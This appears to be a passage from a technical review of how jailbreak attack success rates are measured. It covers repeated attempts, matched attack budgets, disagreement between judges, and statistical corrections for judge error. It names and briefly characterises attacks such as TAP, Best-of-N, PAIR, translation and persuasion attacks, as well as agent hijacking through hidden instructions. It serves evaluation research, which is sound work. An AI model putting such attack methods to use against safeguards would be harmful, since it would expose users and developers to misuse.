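Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks on eight models in this way. They allowed each attack about 50 attempts but sampled only one reply per request for the baseline. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline attack success rate was 31%, and the best attack reached 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the study's 160 unmodified requests to the same model 50 times each, at temperature 2.0. The judge labelled at least one reply harmful for 83% of the requests. Many of the attacks in the original study had scored below 60% on this model.

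The 0.83 is not strictly comparable with the 0.88, because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge. They expect the two judges to agree on most replies but did not test this. The 0.83 may also overstate the danger, because not all of the 160 requests are clearly harmful, as the political ones showed, and a judge that occasionally mislabels a harmless reply has 50 chances to do so on each request. Both problems would affect the attacks' scores as well, so neither weakens the case for a fair baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues ask that any paper reporting a best-of-K ASR show that its attack beats plain resampling with the same K.

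### Repeated attempts as a realistic threat

The best-of-K ASR is still a valid measure, because a person who wants a harmful answer has little reason to stop at the first refusal, and software can send the same request thousands of times. For this reason, Feng and colleagues argue that the ASR over many attempts reflects real risk better than the one-shot ASR.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) takes a similar view in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, released in January 2025. In hijacking, unlike in a jailbreak, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else, but the counting problem is the same. CAISI tested an agent running on a late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the attacks' average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. CAISI recommends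 testing with multiple attempts for applications where an attacker can easily try repeatedly.

Those figures also show why the formula doesn't work on an average. If every attempt had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured 80% means that the risk was very uneven, and CAISI did find large differences between tasks.

Some developers now publish results for several numbers of attempts. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often attacks using hidden instructions succeed, by number of attempts. In a system that operates a graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, it was still 0% after 200 attempts. Reporting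 only the 17.8% would have been accurate, but readers could easily have mistaken it for the risk from a persistent attacker.

An attacker may not realistically get 392 attempts on a hosted service, which can limit the number of requests, notice a stream of refused ones and suspend the account. These controls don't apply when the attacker runs an open-weight model themselves. In either case, a success counted by best-of-K ASR is useful to the attacker only if they can pick out the one harmful reply among hundreds of refusals and useless answers, which is easy for some requests and needs expertise for others. The sensible K therefore depends on how people access the model, and one-shot ASR is still the better measure of what happens when somebody asks once.

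### Comparing attacks on an equal budget

Comparisons mainly require the same K on both sides. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) turned this requirement into a protocol and used it to retest 11 published attacks. They count target calls, where one call is one reply from the target model. Refusals, blocked replies and replies used during an attack's warm-up all count, and a batch of ten replies counts as ten calls. For each request, the harness stops at the first success or when it has used its budget of B calls. ASR@B is the share of requests that succeed within that budget.

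He and colleagues chose to count calls to the target because every attack of this kind has to query the target and anyone can count the queries. Total computation is another possible measure, but outsiders can't determine it for closed models.

The clearest reversal involves two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested on 200 HarmBench requests with Llama Guard 4 as the judge. TAP uses a second language model to revise its prompts, while Best-of-N (BoN) makes small random changes to the text. After five calls, TAP had succeeded on 60.5% of requests and BoN on 43.5%. After 100 calls, BoN was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%. A paper that tested only one of these call limits could have reported either attack as stronger, depending on the limit it used.

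The first gap is too large for chance to explain. The second is nine requests out of 200. If the two results are treated as independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. When they resampled the requests 2,000 times, the curves kept their general shape, although the intervals for some attacks overlapped. The resampling reused the same replies, so it doesn't show how much the results would change if someone ran the attacks again.

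A second set of results further supports the reversal. The table shows the average ASR (%) across five target models on JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 16.4 | 36.4 | 45.2 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 71.6 |
| BoN | 9.2 | 27.2 | 38.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 | 78.6 |
| PAIR | 0.8 | 29.8 | 36.8 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 54.4 |
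| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2 | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.0 | 65.4 | 77.2 |

TAP and BoN tie at 30 calls, and then their order reverses. PAIR ranks last of these four attacks after one call, second after five, and last again from 30 onwards. But ReNeLLM, an attack not in the table, ranks first at every budget.

Averaging over models can hide as much as reporting a single budget. On HarmBench with 100 calls, TAP beat BoN 85.0% to 54.5% on GPT-4o, but BoN beat TAP 71.0% to 22.5% on gpt-oss-120b. BoN is stronger on average given enough attempts, but not on GPT-4o, at least up to 100 calls.

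Other studies have found reversals. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that trailed after one attempt led after 15. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed a ranking by changing the number and arrangement of attempts, and likewise recommend matched budgets.

He and colleagues set every target model to temperature 0. Attempts could still differ because the attacks change the prompt, but resending an unchanged request would have produced nearly the same response. The study therefore doesn't include the resampling baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. It also leaves out multi-turn conversations.

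Attacks that make the same number of target calls can also differ in effort, because they may call helper models too. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ReNeLLM needed one target call to reach an ASR of 60% on JailbreakBench, but it made an average of 17.5 calls to its helper model. PAIR needed 13 target calls and only 7.1 helper calls. ReNeLLM looks far more efficient if access to the target is limited, but less so if the attacker pays for every call. He et al. report the two counts separately for this reason. Neither count includes the time people spent writing prompt templates by hand.

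### Any variant or the best variant

Attempts can also differ by design, as when an attack comes with 50 prompt templates. A paper might count a request as a success if any template works on it, or it might compute a separate ASR for each template and report the highest. Chouldechova and colleagues found the name "Top-1" used for both.

Suppose two templates are tried on the same 100 requests. The first works on 40, the second on 35, and 10 of those requests are ones where both work. Reporting only the best template gives an ASR of 40%. Counting a request as a success if at least one template works gives 65%.

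*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) recommends reporting this gap. The paper accepts that the strongest variant's attack success rate is a meaningful measure of what an attacker can do. But it argues that this rate doesn't show whether an attack works with almost any variant or only after a long search, or how many more requests the variants cover together.

The highest ASR is also biased upwards if researchers choose the best template using the same requests they report results on. If ten templates all have a true ASR of 50%, each measured score on 100 requests will vary by about five points through chance. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the ten will average about 58%. Choosing the template on one set of requests and testing it on another removes this bias. Under the any-template rule, a larger collection of templates still gives a higher score,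 even on new requests.

### Calculating several values of K from one run

An evaluator doesn't need a new experiment for each K. Suppose the harness draws m replies to a request and the judge labels h of them harmful. The chance that a random selection of k replies includes at least one harmful one is

1 − C(m − h, k)/C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. With 20 replies, two of them harmful, this gives a best-of-5 success chance of 44.7% for that request. Averaging over all the requests gives the ASR for k = 5, and repeating the calculation gives the whole curve from 1 to m.

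This is better than estimating p as 2/20 and putting it into the earlier formula, which gives 41.0% here. That method gives results that are too low on average, because the estimate of p is noisy and the formula is curved, so the errors do not cancel out.

The calculation requires a label for every reply, so it does not work if the harness stops at the first success. The attempts must also be interchangeable, as when the harness resends an unchanged request. If an attack adapts to earlier refusals, its attempts must stay in order, and its ASR at five calls is the share of requests that succeeded within the first five. Both cases require a log of the attempts, but Chouldechova and colleagues report that studies often lack records detailed enough to correct a mismatched comparison afterwards.

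## How different judges score the same replies

One-shot and best-of-K scores both count a judge's labels, and two judges can label the same reply differently. Sometimes one label is wrong, but often the judges use different definitions of success, and each label is correct under its own definition.

### Three definitions of success

The loosest definition counts every reply that is not a refusal. Another counts replies with harmful content, and the narrowest counts only replies that would be useful to a wrongdoer. Four possible replies to the fake-charity request show how much these definitions can differ.

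| Reply | Not a refusal | Harmful | Useful to a wrongdoer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the request in other words | Yes | No | No |
| Praises people who cheat donors, but gives no plan | Yes | Yes | No |
| Calls the scheme a crime, then gives a workable plan | Yes, despite the warning | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a detailed plan that would fail | Yes | Yes | Only in appearance |

Researchers have given GPT-4 very different instructions for judging replies, so readers can't tell from the model's name what it was judging. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers and reprinted some of the instructions. In one paper, GPT-4 had to decide whether a text was answering the question or refusing. In another, it had to decide whether a text was harmful, without seeing the request. A third paper had it rate from 1 to 10 how fully a reply broke ethical, legal or safety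 guidelines and completed the task.

*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) requires an answer to be correct, complete and possible to carry out, not just to look useful. The paper presents this as an addition to the looser definitions, because a model that tries to help with fraud has broken its developer's policy even if its advice is wrong.

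The right definition also depends on the harm. Someone planning a fraud needs instructions that work, but a harassing message can do damage by itself. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against applying one definition to every type of harm. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that separately scores legitimization (roughly, whether a reply makes the harm seem acceptable) and enablement (whether it helps someone cause it).

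### Refusal-phrase matching

The simplest kind of judge searches the reply for refusal phrases. It reads only the reply, needs almost no compute and always gives the same text the same label. Ran and colleagues found that it was the second most common method in the papers they reviewed, at 23.1%. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used it as the primary measure for about 215,000 replies, with a list of 30 phrases and a rule that also rejected replies shorter than ten characters.

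Phrase matching counts gibberish, off-topic answers and unusually worded refusals as successes. On 100 human-labelled examples in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), it had a false positive rate of 53.2%, compared with 4.8% for a GPT-4 judge.

Keyword matching can also miss successful attacks, depending on its list of refusal phrases. The list from the paper that introduced AdvBench includes "As an", which is meant to catch "As an AI" but also matches "As an example". Another list adds "illegal" and "unethical", so a workable fraud plan containing either word would count as a refusal.

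A third list includes "Sure, here is a", the kind of opening that GCG is designed to produce. Ran and colleagues tested this list on 50 replies to GCG attacks. All 50 counted as failures under the list, although human annotators had labelled 31 as successes.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns to label replies from examples. HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, takes a description of the harmful behaviour and the reply, and outputs yes or no. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Gemma 2B, to output a score instead. They trained it on about 15,000 replies labelled by their own language-model judge, so it can reproduce that judge's errors.

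Some papers use classifiers that companies built for content moderation. These usually look for harmful content without checking whether it answers the request. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI's moderation service checked for 11 types of content, all related to hate, harassment, self-harm, sex or violence, so a calm, practical plan for a fake charity would not fit any of them.

Other safety classifiers make the opposite error and flag replies that do not complete the request. *Depth, Not Breadth* compared one of these, WildGuard, with a language model that applied HarmBench's criteria to the same saved replies. WildGuard gave a higher attack success rate in every comparison, and inflated it by 41–68% for attacks that disguise a request as code or in another encoding. The researchers rescored all their results with the language model.

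Classifiers can also mislabel replies that differ from their training examples. New attacks may produce stories, computer code or text in another language, and a new defence can change how a model writes. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

### Language models with written criteria

A general-purpose language model can act as the judge. It receives the request, the reply and a set of instructions, and may return a yes or no, a rating, or several ratings that a formula combines. Researchers can change the definition of success by rewriting the instructions, without retraining the model. But the label depends on the wording of the instructions and on the model, which a commercial provider may update at any time. The model may also refuse to process harmful text.

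Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges and gave the same underlying model to the five that needed one. It was an "uncensored" version of Qwen, to make refusals by the judge less likely. The instructions for those five judges differ a good deal:

- JailbreakBench's judge gives one overall verdict.
- JailbreakRadar's judge requires a reply to add something of substance, to provide some of the requested information or show willingness to, and to stay relevant. Incomplete or fictional help can therefore count.
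- StrongREJECT's judge checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is.
- JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply's answer to each.
- JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of the reply and judges only those.

The sixth judge was HarmBench's classifier. The other five all used the same model, yet their agreement with human labels ranged from 81.2% to 92.5% on one set of replies, by a measure that combines precision and recall. The instructions and scoring procedure evidently matter as well as the model.

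### Working out a StrongREJECT score

StrongREJECT's judge produces three numbers for each reply. The first, r, is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two are ratings from 1 to 5 for how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the reply is. The score is

z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8

The second bracket and the division by 8 put the ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ratings of 1 give (1 + 1 − 2)/8 = 0, and two ratings of 5 give (5 + 5 − 2)/8 = 1. The first bracket sets the score to 0 for any refusal.

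Suppose a model answers the fake-charity request with a believable but rather general plan. The judge sets r to 0, s to 3 and c to 4, so

z = (1 − 0)(3 + 4 − 2)/8 = 5/8 = 0.625

Nguyen and colleagues, like Beyer and colleagues, count a score above 0.5 as a success, so this reply is a success under their rule. It would not be with a cut-off of 0.75. If the judge had rated the plan's convincingness 3 instead of 4, the score would be exactly 0.5, and the reply would fail under "above 0.5" but pass under "0.5 or higher".

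If the software averages the raw ratings without rescaling them, every reply that isn't a refusal scores at least 1, clears a cut-off of 0.5 and counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that the thesis behind their paper omits the rescaling from its printed equation, and that the code still needs checking. Their published averages suggest that the code did rescale. In one case, 15 of 50 replies counted as successes and the average score was 0.28. Without rescaling, those 15 alone would have brought the average to at least 0.30.

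The refusal number r covers more than refusals. The instructions tell the judge to set it to 1 if the reply contains nothing relevant or no specific information that would help with the request. Souly and colleagues made r override the ratings because a model that answers a different question can still sound specific and convincing. When the judge is unsure about a rating, however, it has to choose the higher one.

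Neither rating directly measures whether the advice is correct. Wu and colleagues tested judges on 154 replies in which models deliberately gave a wrong answer instead of refusing. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, StrongREJECT's criteria labelled 95.5% of these replies as successes, compared with 57.8% for a plain language-model judge. Their own method, which looks up each step on the web and checks the order of the steps, still labelled 42.2% as successes.

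Another test rearranged the steps of 137 ordinary how-to guides into an order that could not work. Under StrongREJECT's criteria, 136 of the original guides had been labelled successes, and the scrambling changed only 1.5% of those labels. The plain judge changed 71.9% of its labels, but it also changed 26.6% when the new order was valid, so part of its apparent sensitivity to the scrambling was instability.

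These results show a gap between convincing and correct replies, although Wu and colleagues did not verify that each of the 154 replies was wrong. A judge of convincingness works as intended when it passes a convincing mistake, but the gap matters if a paper presents the resulting percentage as a measure of what an attacker could achieve. When Wu and colleagues rescored samples from four public benchmarks, their method rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the replies previously scored as successes on three of them.

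### Eight attacks and three judges

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues scored the same experiment with one judge of each kind. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. The first judge searched for refusal phrases, the second was the classifier from Huang and colleagues' Generation Exploitation study with a cut-off of 0.5, and the third was Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's instructions.

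The table combines the three target models, so each figure is the percentage of 150 cases that counted as a success.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| PAP | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
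| In-context examples | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

The translation attack, which translates the request into languages with little training data, ranks first with two judges and last with the third. PAP, a persuasion-based attack, ranks second to last with phrase matching and first with the rubric.

To find out why translation scored so differently, Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final reply to each of the 50 requests. In 31 cases, the model had only translated the request back into English. A phrase search counts such a reply as a success because it contains no apology. StrongREJECT's instructions classify it as a refusal because it contains no useful information.

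The classifier seems to have made outright mistakes here. It counted 40 of Vicuna's 50 replies as successes, which must include at least 21 of the 31 bare translations. A bare translation only restates the request, so it is hard to see how it could be harmful under any sensible definition, even if it contains alarming words.

No judge was always the strictest. The classifier scored translation much higher than the rubric did, but it counted no successes for DeepInception, which sets the request inside a story, while the rubric counted 56 out of 150. Even phrase matching was sometimes stricter than the rubric. For PAP on Vicuna, the rubric counted all 50 requests as successes and phrase matching counted only 46. Subtracting a fixed amount from one judge's scores therefore won't convert them into another's.

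Some of the differences may come from how the study selected replies. Translation, PAP, PAIR and rewriting produced several replies per request. The phrase search counted a success if any of them lacked a refusal phrase, and the rubric judge scored them all and kept the highest score. The classifier scored only one reply, picked by a separate scoring model, so it had fewer chances to find a success. Reply selection can't explain the DeepInception result, because that attack produced only one reply per request.

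Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their records do not fully specify which replies went to which judge. They replaced StrongREJECT's original judge model with Qwen3-30B and did not check the new one against human labels, so the accuracy Souly and colleagues measured may not apply to it. Qwen3-30B also wrote PAP's prompts and guided PAIR's search. PAP may have ranked first partly because the same model wrote its prompts and judged the replies, though PAIR ranked only sixth of eight with the same judge.

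They also ran each experiment once and did no significance tests. Chance can't explain the gap between 144 successes under one judge and 4 under another, but it could easily reverse the ranking of DeepInception and AutoDAN, which are one success apart under the rubric. The study used three small models and 50 requests, so it is much better evidence that judges disagree than of which attack is strongest.

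### One hundred replies to the same request

In a second experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B without an attack and collected 100 replies to each at temperature 0.8. They applied the same selection steps as before, then counted a request as a success if any of its replies counted as one.

| Judge | One reply per request | 100 replies per request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0% | 100% |
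| Classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Rubric | 0% | 50% |

The three judges agree perfectly that the model is safe when each request gets one reply, but their scores differ by up to 50 points when each gets 100. The perfect score from phrase matching means only that every request got at least one reply without a listed phrase. Some of the replies were incoherent text containing words from the request.

One of the researchers also read the replies and found a successful reply to roughly 42% of the requests, which is close to the rubric's figure. This was one person's informal check, using their own criteria, so it is weak evidence for the rubric, but it suggests that the rise from zero isn't just an effect of the judge.

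Even with the same judge, the ranking of attacks could change with the number of attempts each was allowed. On Vicuna, with the rubric judge, rewriting originally scored 64% and DeepInception 32%, but rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single reply. Nguyen and colleagues then cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five replies, so that each had at most five attempts. DeepInception then scored 66% and rewriting 16%.

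This reversal can't be attributed to the limit on replies alone, because rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and each of its rounds builds on the one before. The experiment shows that the first ranking depended on the set-up, but it doesn't show which attack is better in general.

### Two judges on five million replies

Judges are easiest to compare when they all label the same saved replies. Beyer and colleagues did this with HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned Gemma model. They ran ten attacks on 25 models, using HarmBench's 300 non-copyright requests, and compared the judges on 5,269,564 replies. A reply counted as a successful attack under HarmBench's classifier if the classifier's most probable answer was yes, and under StrongREJECT's model if the score was above 0.5.

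StrongREJECT consistently gave the lower attack success rate (ASR), as its narrower definition would predict. The gap varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models (apparently percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper). There were large differences between models, even among four derived from Mistral 7B.

The gap between judges varies from attack to attack, which matters more than the average gap because it can change rankings. If two attacks both score 60% with HarmBench's judge but 55% and 35% with StrongREJECT's, a paper using StrongREJECT's judge could report that the first attack is clearly more effective.

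Some attack runs failed, but this shouldn't affect the comparison much because both judges scored the same replies. A bigger limitation is that the study has no human labels. Beyer and colleagues argue that when two judges disagree, at least one must also disagree with people, but this follows only if people apply a single definition. A reply can be harmful enough to count under HarmBench's definition and too vague to count under StrongREJECT's, and careful human readers might agree with both labels. The study therefore can't separate the judges' mistakes from differences in their definitions.

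A stricter judge can flag replies that a looser judge passes as safe. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored 12 million replies from a small Qwen model with two judges. The original judge labelled 4.4% of them as successes, and HarmBench's classifier, the stricter of the two, labelled only 0.3%. Both judges labelled 0.12% as successes, so the original judge had passed as safe more than half of the replies that HarmBench's classifier flagged.

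Some evaluators use a panel of judges. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a jailbreak counts only if at least four of five language models, each from a different developer, rate the reply as harmful. The researchers chose this rule because a single judge tends to rate replies that begin by agreeing as harmful, even when the rest is harmless. The same panel judged every target model, which makes comparisons within the study fairer. The panel's scores are not comparable with those from a single judge, because requiring agreement lowers the ASR, as the Qwen results show.

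### The judge's temperature

The same judge can give the same reply different labels under the same instructions. If the judge is a language model running above temperature 0, its verdicts are partly random. Larsen's study used such a judge, and it sometimes labeled identical text differently.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured the effect in *The Great Pretender*. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two versions of Llama Guard as judges. For each attack, they collected up to ten verdicts and counted the attack as a success only if every verdict was "harmful".

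The paper contradicts itself about its main result. According to its list of contributions, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 "inflates" the single-verdict attack success rate (ASR) by up to 54 points. In the results, the ASR falls. The largest change is a 54-point drop for an attack called Crescendo, from 86% at temperature 0 to 32% at temperature 1, and it is for ten verdicts that all have to agree, not for one.

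The arithmetic supports the version in the results. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge labels a reply harmful 90% of the time. The reply then has a 90% chance of counting as a success with one verdict, but only a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance if ten verdicts must all label it harmful. At temperature 0 the judge always gives its more probable label, so the reply counts as a success however many verdicts are required. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the attack success rate at temperature 0 was the same for one verdict as for ten.

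Slight inconsistency in the judge's verdicts could produce the whole drop. If every reply judged harmful at temperature 0 had a 90.6% chance of the same verdict at temperature 1, requiring all ten verdicts to be harmful would reduce the ASR from 86% to 32% (0.86 × 0.906¹⁰ ≈ 0.32). A single verdict per reply would give about 78%, a loss of only eight points.

A higher judge temperature can also raise a single-verdict ASR. If the judge labels a reply harmful 40% of the time at temperature 1, that reply counts toward the ASR in 40% of runs at that temperature but never at temperature 0. The net effect depends on how many replies lie on each side of the borderline, so raising the judge's temperature doesn't consistently raise the ASR.

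Monteuuis and colleagues also report that using one verdict, rather than requiring ten to agree, overstates the ASR by 12 to 24 points. But requiring more verdicts to agree can only lower the score, so some drop was inevitable with a noisy judge. Calling the higher number an overstatement assumes that the unanimous verdict is correct. Under that rule, a reply with nine harmful verdicts and one safe one counts as a failed attack, although most people would probably trust the nine. A majority vote would be less biased towards "safe".

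The evidence comes from a very small test. The results section mentions a set of ten prompts, where changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points. An appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts, but JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, contains fewer than that. The headline percentages fit ten prompts with five runs each, since 86% is 43 out of 50 and 32% is 16 out of 50.

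Treating those 50 runs as independent gives 95% intervals of about 74–93% and 21–46%. The runs reuse the same ten prompts, so the real uncertainty is larger. The fall is too big to dismiss, but its size on a full benchmark could be quite different. Both judges were Llama Guard models, and a language model given a long rubric may react differently to temperature. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same regardless of how many verdicts had to agree.

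Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of this noise without extra computation. Mu instead ran the five language-model judges at temperature 1.0, so some of the smaller differences between them could be due to chance.

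## How judge errors distort success rates

Even when everyone agrees on what counts as a success, a judge can mislabel replies. Flagging harmless replies raises the measured attack success rate (ASR), and passing harmful ones lowers it. These errors rarely cancel out, and their effect depends on how often the model actually complies.

### From the true rate to the reported one

Let a be the true rate, the share of replies that really are harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it labels harmful. Out of 1,000 replies, 1,000 × a are harmful, and the judge catches a fraction TPR of them. The other 1,000 × (1 − a) are harmless, and it wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives

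expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10. If the true rate is 50%, the errors cancel and the expected ASR is also 50%. If the true rate is 2%, the expected ASR is 11.6%, almost six times too high, because there are 49 harmless replies for every harmful one and the judge marks 10% of them as harmful. If the true rate is 90%, the expected ASR is 82%, which makes a very unsafe model look somewhat safer than it is.

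If the judge has the same error rates on two models, and its TPR is higher than its FPR, the safer model still gets the lower expected score. The expected gap between their scores is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, so with this judge a true gap of 20 points becomes 16.

Comparisons go wrong when the error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally unsafe models and a judge that is equally accurate on both. Their figures imply these error rates:

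| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

Model B's measured success rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60, and model A's is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. Model B appears 14 points less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. Readers could not detect this from a paper that reported only the judge's accuracy.

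The example is hypothetical, but Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case. In a 2024 jailbreak paper, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion found that both of their judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, but rarely made this mistake on other models. With a rule-based judge, their attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT-based judge, the order was reversed, at 64% and 36%. If both judges applied the same definition to the same replies, at least one must have had different error rates on the two models, because constant error rates would have preserved the order.

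Judge errors can also reverse the ranking of two attacks, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Suppose attack A actually succeeds on 30% of requests and attack B on 20%, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the harmful replies from each. If A's failures are clean refusals, which the judge wrongly flags 2% of the time, and B's failures are rambling text, which it wrongly flags 20% of the time, A scores about 28% and B scores 34%.

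### Working back to the true rate

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to language-model judges, provided that TPR is higher than FPR. In the example above, it gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50 for model A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50 for model B, which removes the false gap between them.

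The correction works less well when TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by their difference (Youden's J), and a small J magnifies every error in the numerator. With 300 replies and an ASR near 50%, chance alone gives a margin of about ±6 points. Dividing by a J of 0.6 widens that to ±9 points, and dividing by a J of 0.1 widens it to ±57, which is too wide to be useful. Uncertainty about TPR and FPR widens the margin further. The estimate can be negative if the ASR falls below the estimated FPR.

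A reported ASR of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, warns that a 0% rate from a judge that misses most failures puts no limit on the true rate without human labels, which are needed to establish the judge's TPR. If the labels showed that a judge catches 20% of harmful replies, and it flagged none out of 500, the true rate would probably be below about 3%. Without the TPR, the zero could mean either that the model is safe or that the judge misses nearly all harmful replies.

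Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model saves money on human labels, but Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it can be worse than no correction. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, applying the error rates measured on model A to model B's score gives model B a corrected rate of (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 73%. The false gap between the models grows from 14 points to 23.

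Fiedler also found the problem in real data, although the judges were marking exam answers rather than checking for harm. On biology questions, a judge based on Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. In the harder of the two subjects, a comparison that used one set of error rates for all models gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model.

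Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before using the same error rates for all of them, and adds that similar values are necessary but not sufficient. In the example above, J is exactly 0.6 for both models, but the same error rates would not be correct for both.

An alternative called PPI++ held up better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from human labels on a sample of the model's own replies and uses the judge only to adjust them:

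a ≈ human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other replies − judge's rate on the sample)

where λ is a weight chosen to reduce the estimate's variance. If people label 30% of a sample harmful, the judge flags 40% of the same sample and 44% of the other replies, and λ is 0.5, the estimate is 30% + 0.5 × 4%, or 32%. The judge's tendency to flag too much drops out because it affects both of the judge's rates. But every model in the comparison needs its own human labels.

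### Four judges on 596 labelled replies

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured judges' errors on the 596 replies that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their classifier. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao took the majority label as correct. The judges were HarmBench's own classifier and three small general-purpose models given a short rubric.

Gao reports precision (the share of flagged replies that really are harmful) and recall (another name for TPR). The published figures imply that 270 of the replies, or 45%, were harmful. The last two columns are calculated from that count.

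| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | FPR | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 0.16 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 0.13 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 0.01 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.01 | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same replies, with a true rate of 45%, could produce a published ASR from 3% to 53%. Qwen2.5-3B had fairly high precision, since 16 of the 18 replies it flagged were harmful, but it missed the other 254 harmful replies.

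Gao advises researchers to prefer a dedicated classifier to a prompted model, but this test favours the classifier because the replies come from the classifier's own validation set. The prompted models were also small (3 to 7 billion parameters), and Gao did not tune the rubric. In Mu's comparison of judges, a single Qwen model scored well with several sets of instructions, which suggests that prompted judges need not have low recall. Gao's results are better evidence that an unchecked judge can be very bad than that classifiers are better judges than prompted models.

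### What a precision correction leaves out

Gao also suggests multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision, a simpler correction than the Rogan–Gladen formula. For HarmBench's classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835, or about 44%, close to the true 45%. For Phi-3.5-mini, it gives 36% × 0.81, or about 29%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 36%.

The reason is that precision accounts only for false alarms. Multiplying by it removes the harmless replies from the count but does not add back the harmful ones that the judge missed, so the result is an estimate of TPR × a. That is nearly the same as a when the judge catches 97% of harmful replies, but much lower when it catches 65%. Dividing by recall as well repairs the estimate:

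a = ASR × precision / recall

For Phi-3.5-mini, 29% / 0.648 brings the figure back to 45%. Gao acknowledges that the precision correction does not help with low recall.

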